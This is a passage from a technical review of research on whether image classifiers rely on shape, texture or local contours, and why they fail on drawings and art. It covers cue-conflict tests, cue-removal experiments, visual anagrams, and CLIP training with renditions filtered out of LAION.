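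As a control, Lu and colleagues trained a network on the same range of blurred, faint and colourless images in random order. After the early part of training, its shape bias was consistently lower than that of the network trained in infant-to-adult order. Both networks had seen the same kinds of alteration, so a difference in their accuracy on renditions would be difficult to attribute to familiarity with altered images. However, Lu and colleagues compared only the two networks' shape and texture answers.

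### A separating experiment on renditions

Training on drawings is another possible common cause of higher shape bias and better accuracy on drawings. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 had a shape bias of 20% after ordinary ImageNet training, 29% after learning to match altered copies of photographs, and 46% after learning to match photographs with sketches. A network trained this way may also recognise drawings well simply because it has seen so many of them.

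Changing the architecture avoids this problem, since the training images can stay the same. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread out the positions that a trained network's pooling layers combine, so that each output covers a larger area, then retrained only the last layer on each of several small datasets. Accuracy fell slightly on sketches, from 54.5% to 53.6%, and more on dog breeds, from 71.5% to 58.7%. A different network, trained from the start with spread-out convolutions, reached 57.6% on sketches. But Sawada and colleagues did not measure shape bias on cue-conflict images, and they trained the last layers on sketches, so these results are weak evidence about networks trained only on photographs.

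A proper test would vary augmentation and shape bias independently. Researchers could train one ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and one without, then adjust the scale and shift of the channels in each, as Mummadi and colleagues did, to produce versions with low and high shape bias. The images used for this adjustment should not look like paintings or drawings, because those would make renditions more familiar to the network. Higher accuracy on ImageNet-R in the high-shape-bias versions, with or without DeepAugment, would support the claim that shape bias improves accuracy. If accuracy depended only on DeepAugment, that would support the view that augmentation raises shape bias and accuracy separately.

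Nobody appears to have run this full experiment on renditions, though two results each cover part of it. The label comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that learning shape matters, but the last training stage of Shape-ResNet suggests that part of the gain doesn't need a higher shape bias.

Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence without training new networks. They could test the two networks from the infant-vision study, one trained in the normal order and one in the random order, on objects that both learned to classify. They could also test the edge-map networks on the 20 classes used in their training, but they would need to report results for paintings, toys and embroidery separately from those for line drawings, because line drawings resemble the edge maps those networks were trained on.

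## Whether the cue-conflict test measures reliance on texture

Nearly all the shape-bias figures so far come from the same 1,280 cue-conflict images. These show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, whereas the texture account claims that networks rely on texture and lose accuracy when it is missing. Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may follow the texture because it is so prominent in these images, even if the network could classify an ordinary photograph without it. They also make three specific objections to the test.

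### Contours, backgrounds and icons

One objection is that style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with texture, especially from source images that showed many copies of an object. A network that labels a boat covered in a pattern of chairs as "chair" may have recognised the shape of the chair legs.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that the textures in the conflict images carry shape information. They compared how well networks recognised each class in these images with how well they recognised it in silhouettes and edge drawings. If the textures carried no shape information, accuracy on them should be unrelated to accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, but it was partly correlated with both. Accuracy on the shapes in the conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. The test therefore seems to measure sensitivity to local contours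 more than to an object's overall outline.

Another objection is that the texture fills the background as well as the object. ResNet-50 averages each feature over 49 positions before classifying the image. If an aeroplane's contours produce a response of 1 at 10 positions and a clock texture produces the same response at 40, the averages are about 0.2 and 0.8. ResNet-50 can therefore classify the image as a clock just because the clock texture covers more of it.

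*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks on conflict images with the texture removed from the background. The same networks showed substantially more shape bias on these images, and for standard networks the increase was about as large as that from training on stylised images. The original test therefore exaggerates the preference for texture. However, a plain background also makes the object's outline easier to see, so the increase may not come entirely from the reduction in texture.

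The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own study but did not repeat the cue-conflict experiment with them, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Kim and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people's shape bias is as high as 95.9% partly because the textures are hard to recognise. They asked 22 people to identify both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, and they often disagreed about the textures.

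### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed a different test, in which they weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels across, so it may still contain a dog's whole face.
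- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. These squares are about 37 pixels across, so the cuts may run through the face.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and gives more weight to pixels of similar colour.
- **Colour:** they converted the photograph to greyscale.

The bilateral filter smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Suppose a pixel in a cat's fur has a brightness of 100, and its neighbours are two fur pixels at 90 and 110 and a wall pixel at 250. A plain average of the four is 137.5, which would blur the cat into the wall. If the wall pixel instead gets a weight of 0.1 and the others 1, the average is about 105, which smooths the fur and keeps the edge.

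Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds. The next table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer and with more augmentation.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
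| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter removed texture and almost three quarters when shuffling removed local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture but did much better, so the standard model's heavy dependence on local shape comes at least partly from training. CLIP, which learned from captioned web images that include drawings and art, had the results closest to people's.

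Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on other kinds of images. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. This agrees with the evidence from Stylized-ImageNet that training data strongly affects which cues a network uses.

A small loss of accuracy after a cue is removed does not prove that the cue is unimportant. People's success with silhouettes shows that they can use global shape, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy after the nine large squares were shuffled because they could still recognise the object from its parts. Similarly, a network that can identify a cat from either its fur or its outline loses no accuracy when only one of them is removed.

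This matters for renditions because a line drawing can remove texture, colour and shading together. Burgert and colleagues also removed cues in pairs, using networks trained on ImageNet and then on other sets of photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. This supports their view that shape matters most, though none of the alterations removes a cue completely.

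### How much texture the filter removed

To check their alterations, Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one preserved. Their texture measure averages brightness variation in small areas and the share of the image made up of fine detail. Their shape measure compares the edges and brightness gradients of the altered image with those of the original. The table gives both measures as a percentage of the original.

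| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur | 19% | 36% |
| Shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid | 100% | 18% |

The bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference biases the comparison towards the conclusion that shape matters more. Box blur removes more texture but also destroys most of the shape, so a stronger filter would not solve the problem.

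After a rough correction for how much of each feature was removed, the standard ResNet-50 still seems to rely more on local shape than on texture. It lost about 20% of its accuracy when the filter removed 48% of the texture, or 0.4 points for each percentage point of texture. It lost about 72% when shuffling removed 82% of the shape, or 0.9 points for each percentage point of shape. However, the two measures are not really on the same scale, and removing the second half of the texture might reduce accuracy far more than removing the first.

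The measures also define texture narrowly. Geirhos and colleagues count a zebra's stripes as texture, but the filter mostly preserves them because they have strong edges. The 80% in the first table therefore measures how well ResNet-50 performs when fine surface detail is removed but patterns such as stripes and spots mostly remain.

Shuffling has the opposite problem, because it can damage textures with large elements. If the spots on an animal's coat are 50 pixels across, squares 37 pixels across cannot contain a whole spot. The texture measure wouldn't detect this damage, because the cuts create sharp new edges that count as fine detail, and the formula treats any value above 100% as 100%. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to "local shape" may therefore come from damage to coarse texture.

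The new edges can also lower a network's accuracy by themselves. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of the shuffled grid over photographs without moving the squares. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines therefore accounted for about half of the loss, though they also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, scored 91% with the lines alone and 35% with full shuffling, so most of its loss came from the shuffling itself.

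The modern ResNet-50 may have done better partly because it was already familiar with edges like those in a shuffled photograph. Its training included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which covers part of the image. Both produce abrupt rectangular edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may have affected their results. The network may have learned to ignore these edges without changing how much it relies on local shape.

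Another weakness is that most of the 800 photographs were the ones a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. A very clear photograph of a cat probably contains enough other evidence for a classifier to recognize the cat without texture, but a less clear one may not.

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on the validation photographs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average share of accuracy kept after the filter fell to 62%, compared with 24% after shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid. Texture therefore matters more on this wider set, though telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than choosing among 16 categories. The order stayed the same, and reliance on local shape exceeded reliance on texture for 88% of classes. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the exceptions, with unusually low reliance on local shape.

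These results make it plausible that local shape, not texture, is the main cue classifiers use in ImageNet photographs. But a network that loses 38% of its accuracy after a filter removes only about half of the texture still relies on texture to some extent.

### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues object that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. As they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets' weights from 32 bits to 2, shape bias rose while the networks got worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

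They also object to limiting a network's answers to 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not among the options, the test records "cat" as its answer. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, convolutional networks recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the old conflict images.

But correcting for this does not weaken the case for texture bias, as ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with the limited options and 18% with all the classes. The low accuracies suggest that networks often recognise neither cue because the images are so unusual, which makes the ratio a poor guide to how they classify photographs.

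#### New images for each cue

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, produced the separate shape and texture scores given earlier for networks trained with augmentation. They make a shape image by isolating the object, blurring its surface and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They make a texture image by cutting patches from the object's interior and rearranging them. The dataset has 6,000 source photographs, 300 for each of 20 classes. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. With all 1,000 classes as possible answers, convolutional networks recognised on average 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

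BagNet-33 scores 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, while the standard ResNet-50 scores 0.56 and 0.57, so the new images do distinguish a network limited to small patches from one that can use larger areas. ResNet-152 scores 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture, which fits the suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that larger networks do better on renditions partly because they depend less on texture.

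ResNet-50's nearly equal scores do not mean it uses the two cues equally in a photograph that contains both. The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a clear dominant cue, most differences between training methods became statistically insignificant.

Their validation also depends partly on their expectations. They assumed that several kinds of augmentation should increase shape preference and that adversarial training should not, then counted it as a success when their test agreed. The cue-conflict test shows a large rise in shape bias after adversarial training, which they call counterintuitive, but the rise could be a real effect that white contours on a black background fail to capture.

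#### Shape scores and accuracy on ImageNet-R

Kim and colleagues found that networks with higher scores for both shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did not compare the scores with accuracy on renditions. The next table makes this comparison for several ResNet-50s, using ImageNet-R accuracies from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. The shape-bias figures are Kim and colleagues' measurements, so they differ slightly from earlier ones.

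| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape score | Texture score | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 36.2% |
| MoCo v3 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 37.1% |
| Shape-ResNet | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 38.9% |
| Mixed images with shape labels | 31% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 40.6% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision) | 19% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 41.6% |
| Adversarial, changes up to 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 41.0% |
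| Adversarial, changes up to 4 | 64% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 38.9% |

In the first five rows, accuracy on renditions follows the shape score much more closely than it follows shape bias. The modern recipe has the lowest shape bias in the table but the highest shape score and the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R. It also has by far the highest texture score, so here too accuracy on renditions improved without the model getting worse at using texture.

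The scores may also explain why Shape-ResNet kept about half of its gain on renditions after its shape bias had returned to normal. Training on stylised and ordinary images together raised the shape score to 0.73, and the final round of ordinary training lowered it only to 0.68. The network seems to have kept most of its improved ability to recognise shapes, while again classifying more often by texture when shape and texture conflict.

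The adversarially trained networks do not fit this pattern. With changes of up to 1, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by almost 5 points without an increase in the shape score. The pattern in the other rows could also have a simpler cause, since a network that handles unfamiliar line drawings well would do better on both tests, whatever it relies on in photographs.

### Visual anagrams and global shape

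None of these shape images specifically tests whether a network uses the overall arrangement of an object. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. Since the pieces are identical, a network has to use their arrangement to identify both animals correctly.

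They generated these pairs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove for both arrangements. The algorithm moves the pieces of the second prediction back into the first arrangement and combines the two predictions, so the image gradually comes to satisfy both.

The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a network identifies both images correctly, so random guessing would score about 1.2% (1 in 81). The standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and BagNet-33 scored 5.5%. A transformer (a network that compares distant parts of an image directly) scored 23.6% after standard ImageNet training, while SigLIP, a similar transformer trained on images and text, scored 77.8%. The best networks approached human scores.

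Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Adversarial training didn't improve it either. Doshi and colleagues also found that the parts of an image that most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images were often small, detailed patches instead of the whole object. A model can therefore have a high shape bias because it uses texture less or local contours better, without using global shape much.

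Doshi and colleagues measured how similar ResNet-50's features were for two images made from the same pieces but showing different animals, and for two images of the same animal made from different pieces. Even in the last layer, the features were more similar for the images that shared pieces. In a large network trained on images and text, the features after the middle layers were more similar for the images of the same animal. ResNet-50's features evidently depend more on the pieces than on the animal they form.

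But the anagrams are also renditions, because Doshi and colleagues asked the diffusion model for paintings with a simple black paint texture on a grey background. A network could fail because it can't use global shape or because it has rarely seen paintings. Networks that had seen more varied web images may have an advantage for the second reason alone. If a network recognised 41% of the individual images, and its successes on the two images in a pair were independent, it would get about 17% of pairs right, the same as ResNet-50.

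Networks trained on stylised images had seen painted surfaces and still did poorly, which counts against familiarity as the whole explanation. The anagrams and Burgert and colleagues' 3 by 3 shuffling both suggest that a standard ResNet-50 makes limited use of global arrangement, but neither test shows that the other evidence it uses is texture.

### Texture in real photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture bias in real photographs instead of conflict images. They first gave 362,880 generated pictures of 56 textures, such as grids and fluffy surfaces, to ResNet-50. The network classified more than 25,000 of them, or about 7%, with close to 100% confidence. Its labels often made sense, such as "window screen" for a grid. This shows that texture alone can be enough for a confident answer, but not that a network needs texture to recognise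 an object.

To study photographs, they needed to know which texture each one contained. They recorded how strongly each texture was associated with each of the 1,000 classes, then chose a texture for a photograph x with

texture(x) = the i that maximises cos(p(x), aᵢ)

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the 1,000 classes for photograph x, aᵢ is the list of associations for texture i, and cos measures how similar the two lists are. If the network's probabilities for a photograph resemble its typical response to grids, the method labels the photograph "grid".

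Hoak and colleagues then identified the most common texture for each class. In ImageNet's validation set, networks were up to about 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with their class's usual texture than on the others. More than 90% of the images in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, had a texture that did not match their true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains these mistakes.

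This conclusion is partly circular, because the method infers the texture from the network's answer. If ResNet-50 mistakes a photograph of an insect for a honeycomb, its output probabilities resemble those it gives for honeycomb textures, so the method is likely to assign such a texture even if the photograph contains none. It then attributes the error to the mismatch between this texture and the insect. The same could happen with almost any confident mistake.

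A human check gives the method some support. Ten graduate students each chose among four possible textures for 200 validation photographs, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was 13% for "cobwebbed". The check did not cover ImageNet-A, where the circularity matters most.

The accuracy lost after bilateral filtering is better evidence that texture matters in real photographs, because Burgert and colleagues altered the photographs directly and did not have to infer the texture from the answer they were trying to explain.

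### How local contours could cause failures on renditions

If networks depend mainly on local contours, they could fail on renditions even with no texture bias. A photograph of a cat shows the detailed contours of its eyelids, nostrils and paws. A cartoonist may replace the eyes with dots, the nose with a triangle and each paw with a single curve. People can still recognise the cat, but the drawing lacks the local patterns that a network learned from photographs.

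Even a careful drawing that puts every contour in the right place changes how those contours look to a convolution. Take a very small grid with the weights −1 and +1, which subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right:

| | Pixel values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge between dark fur and a light wall | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0 |
| Black line on white paper | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, −1, 1, 0 |

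The edge in the photograph produces a single positive response. The drawn line produces a negative response followed by a positive one, and a thicker line would move the two responses farther apart. Later layers that have learned to combine single edges into an eye may not recognise the same eye drawn with lines. This would help explain why Efthymiadis and colleagues found that changing only the thickness of the training lines greatly affected accuracy on sketches.

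The local-shape explanation and the texture account make different predictions for some renditions. If networks depend on local contours, they should do fairly well on a realistic bronze lion, which lacks the texture of fur but keeps most of the contours around the eyes and paws. They should do worse on a plush panda, which keeps the soft fur but has a simplified face. The texture account predicts the reverse. Cartoons do not help distinguish the two explanations, because they usually change both cues.

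The networks may have failed on Baker and colleagues' glass figurines because they rely on texture, or because reflections and bright lines inside the figure add contours that the animal does not have.

None of the four groups tested their measures on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so applying their results from photographs to renditions is an inference, and the available figures give some reason to be cautious about it. The modern ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was removed, compared with 28% for the standard one. A similar modern training recipe raised accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 36.2% to 41.6%. If reliance on local contours were the main cause of failure, one might expect a larger improvement, unless the modern network had mostly learned to tolerate the cuts used to remove local shape.

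## Models trained on web images that include drawings and art

The texture and local-shape accounts both depend on what a network learns from photographs. Researchers can test the unfamiliarity account by adding renditions to the training images and checking whether accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rises more than it does from adding the same number of photographs.

### ImageNet-21K and Instagram

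Hendrycks and colleagues tried two larger training collections. The first, ImageNet-21K, is a fuller version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and it excludes renditions too. The second is about a billion Instagram images labeled with their hashtags. They trained each network on one of these collections first and then on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | First collection | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap (points) |
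|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | None | 6.2% | 57.5% | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | Instagram | 4.1% | 24.2% | 20.1 |

ImageNet-21K lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points, while the Instagram images lowered it by 33.3. (The text of the paper calls the second change an improvement of 37.5%, which matches neither the difference of 33.3 points nor the relative reduction of 58%.)

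Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains many artistic renditions, and they see no reason to think the training images exclude them. Without examining those images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network.

Training on ImageNet-21K did help on other tests. It reduced ResNet-50's corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 65.8 and raised its accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%. The network's score on images of clothes that nobody is wearing rose from 50.5 to 63.0. The network evidently learned something useful from the extra photographs, but hardly any of it carried over to renditions.

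A comparison with augmentation also suggests that the Instagram images helped by supplying renditions. On artificially damaged photographs, the same ResNeXt-101 had a lower corruption error with DeepAugment and AugMix (44.5) than with the Instagram images (51.7). But on ImageNet-R, the augmented network misclassified 47.9% of renditions, about twice as many as the Instagram network.

However, the Instagram collection is about 70 times as large as ImageNet-21K, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested the two with different networks. Instagram training also raised accuracy from 10.2% to 45.4% on ImageNet-A, which consists almost entirely of photographs, so part of the gain on renditions may come from a general improvement. A fairer test would compare collections of the same size that differ only in whether they include renditions.

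### CLIP and its captions

CLIP is the best-known network trained on web images that include drawings and art. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has no fixed list of classes. OpenAI's short account of the project, *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking out the text that belongs to an image from 32,768 candidates.

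One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a text. The probability that text j belongs to image i is

p(j | i) = exp(Iᵢ · Tⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(Iᵢ · Tₖ / τ)

Here Iᵢ and Tⱼ are the two lists, scaled to the same length, and their product Iᵢ · Tⱼ is high when they are similar. The number τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose a cartoon lobster has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other candidate, and τ is 0.01. The first caption is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the second, so its probability is 99.3%. Training adjusts both parts to raise the probability of the true caption.

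To use CLIP as an ImageNet classifier, researchers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lobster", and pick the class whose caption is most similar to the image. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compare a ResNet-101 with two versions of CLIP that both use ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP networks. The second version was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

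| Network | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.2% | 65.6% | 39.8% | 27.6% |
| CLIP | OpenAI's collection | 63.4% | 56.0% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| CLIP | LAION-400M | 62.9% | 55.1% | 73.5% | 49.4% |

OpenAI's CLIP is about 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet photographs, but 29 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 15 points more accurate on sketches. It therefore has high effective robustness to renditions.

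Captions might explain CLIP's robustness, since the same word, such as "lobster", could accompany a photograph, a cartoon and a plush toy. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of photographs, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on these test sets. Captions alone therefore do not make a network robust, so the web images are the most likely source of CLIP's advantage.

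Results from further training on ImageNet support this conclusion. When OpenAI trained a new final classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not rise. *Interpreting CLIP* finds that fine-tuning robust CLIP models on ImageNet reduces their robustness, though much of it remains.

### Removing the images closest to the test sets

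Web collections may contain the test images themselves, because the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also came from the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M for near duplicates, which differ from a test image by no more than a small shift or crop. They found near duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images (3.1%) and 297 ImageNet-R images (1.0%). ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 18 ImageNet-Sketch images.

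CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, with accuracy of 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% on those with an almost exact copy. Similar training images may have caused this difference, but common objects that are easy to draw probably also have more lookalikes on the web.

To test the effect of similar images directly, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. They began with a version of LAION from which they had deleted repeated images, leaving about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They then made LAION no more similar to each test image than ImageNet is:

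1. For a test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
3. Repeat this for every image in the test set.

They measured similarity with the features of another CLIP network. Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a lobster is a photograph with a similarity of 0.5. They would remove a LAION drawing of a lobster with a similarity of 0.8 but keep a drawing of a bicycle with a similarity of 0.3, unless it was too close to another test image.

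| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a typical ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would recognise only about 14% of the sketches. CLIP's advantage over such a model fell from about 36 points to 31, so roughly 85% of it remained. They conclude that its training images' similarity to the test images is not the main reason for CLIP's success.

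This rules out copying as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP can learn to recognise drawings by training on photographs alone. The procedure matches only the closest image, and LAION is so large that it still had far more images just below the limit. For ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million remaining LAION images were close to the limit, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet.

Many of the remaining images were drawings. If a test image shows a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs but can leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. They had considered removing all sketches, but thought it unclear whether that category should include, for example, tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

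### Removing renditions altogether

The same researchers, with two others, later settled on a definition of a rendition and tried to remove every one. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts LAION's images into photographs, renditions and an ambiguous group, based mainly on texture. An image that keeps fine-grained texture counts as a photograph, even if it is somewhat blurry or has a fake background. An image with flat or simplified textures, such as a sketch, painting or graphic, counts as a rendition. The ambiguous group includes collages and tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back.

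One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images in this way. The researchers used 13,000 to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, and kept the other 6,000 for tuning and checking them. They used one classifier to find photographs and another to find renditions.

Since even a small share of missed renditions could spoil the experiment, they accepted an image only if the classifier was very confident. They set each confidence threshold so that 98% of the accepted images in one set of 3,000 were classified correctly. These strict thresholds excluded most of the roughly 200 million images, leaving 57 million photographs, which they call LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions.

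#### Checking the filter

Of the other 3,000 images, 95% of those accepted as photographs and 98% of those accepted as renditions were accepted correctly. Two more annotators then labelled these images independently. The majority label matched the original for 93% of the images, and using majority labels hardly changed the classifiers' results.

The filter was accurate but not perfect. If 1% of the images in LAION-Natural were renditions, it would contain about 570,000 renditions, far more than ImageNet does.

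The definition can also admit photographs of renditions such as a bronze lion or a wooden toy, because they have plenty of fine texture. The annotator labelled at least one sculpture and a large wooden ant as photographs. LAION-Natural may therefore still include many sculptures and toys, so the experiment tests the effect of excluding drawings, paintings and graphics better than the effect of excluding three-dimensional renditions.

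Using the classifiers on other datasets, the researchers found that at least 6.4% of the images left after their earlier removal experiment, or about 11 million, were renditions. This helps explain why CLIP had kept most of its advantage. They estimate that between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images are renditions. These seem to make no difference, since ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without them did about as well on every test as ones trained on the same number of ordinary ImageNet images.

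The test sets also contained a mix of image types. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, the annotator labelled 859 as renditions, 119 as ambiguous and 22 as photographs. The researchers therefore made cleaned versions of the test sets, keeping only the images that the classifiers confidently assigned to the right group. The cleaned ImageNet-R has 15,847 images, about half of the original.

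#### Accuracy without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same CLIP network on several collections of 57 million images. The next table gives average accuracy over five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The latter are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, a collection that includes paintings, clip art, infographics and quick drawings.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
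|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A network trained only on photographs had 22.0% accuracy on renditions, compared with 40.7% for one trained on a random sample of LAION. On the cleaned test sets, its accuracy was less than half that of the other network. The two were about equally accurate on photographs, so the gap was not due to weaker object recognition overall.

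The second row provides the comparison missing from the Instagram experiment. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 18.5 points. The total number of images, the network and the training task stayed the same, so the gain must come from the kind of images.

The researchers also compared photographs-only training with random samples at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the network trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on a random sample on most of the cleaned sets of renditions. For example, it might recognise 20% of the images in a set where the other recognised 50%. The stable ratio suggests that collecting more photographs would not close the gap. The researchers see no sign that the ratio would change with billions of images, but this is a conjecture.

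When CLIP was trained only on photographs, it lost most of its advantage in effective robustness over ImageNet-trained ResNets on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, it had about as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION images. Photographs from the web evidently make a network more robust to other kinds of photograph but help much less with drawings and art.

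Extra photographs do help somewhat. When the researchers added renditions to collections of photographs, networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Some of what a network learns from photographs must therefore be useful for drawings too. But adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

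Training on the random sample gave about the same accuracy on renditions as training on the collection with 13 million clear renditions, even though the random sample contained only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million. The random sample also included ambiguous images, which the other collection leaves out, and these may have compensated for the smaller number of clear renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect images that mix photographic and drawn elements to be especially helpful, but they did not test this.

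They also did not control which objects appeared in each collection. Some objects may be common in drawings but rare in photographs, so removing renditions could also have removed most examples of those objects. This probably had only a small effect overall, because accuracy on photographs stayed the same.

### Shape as a cause or a by-product

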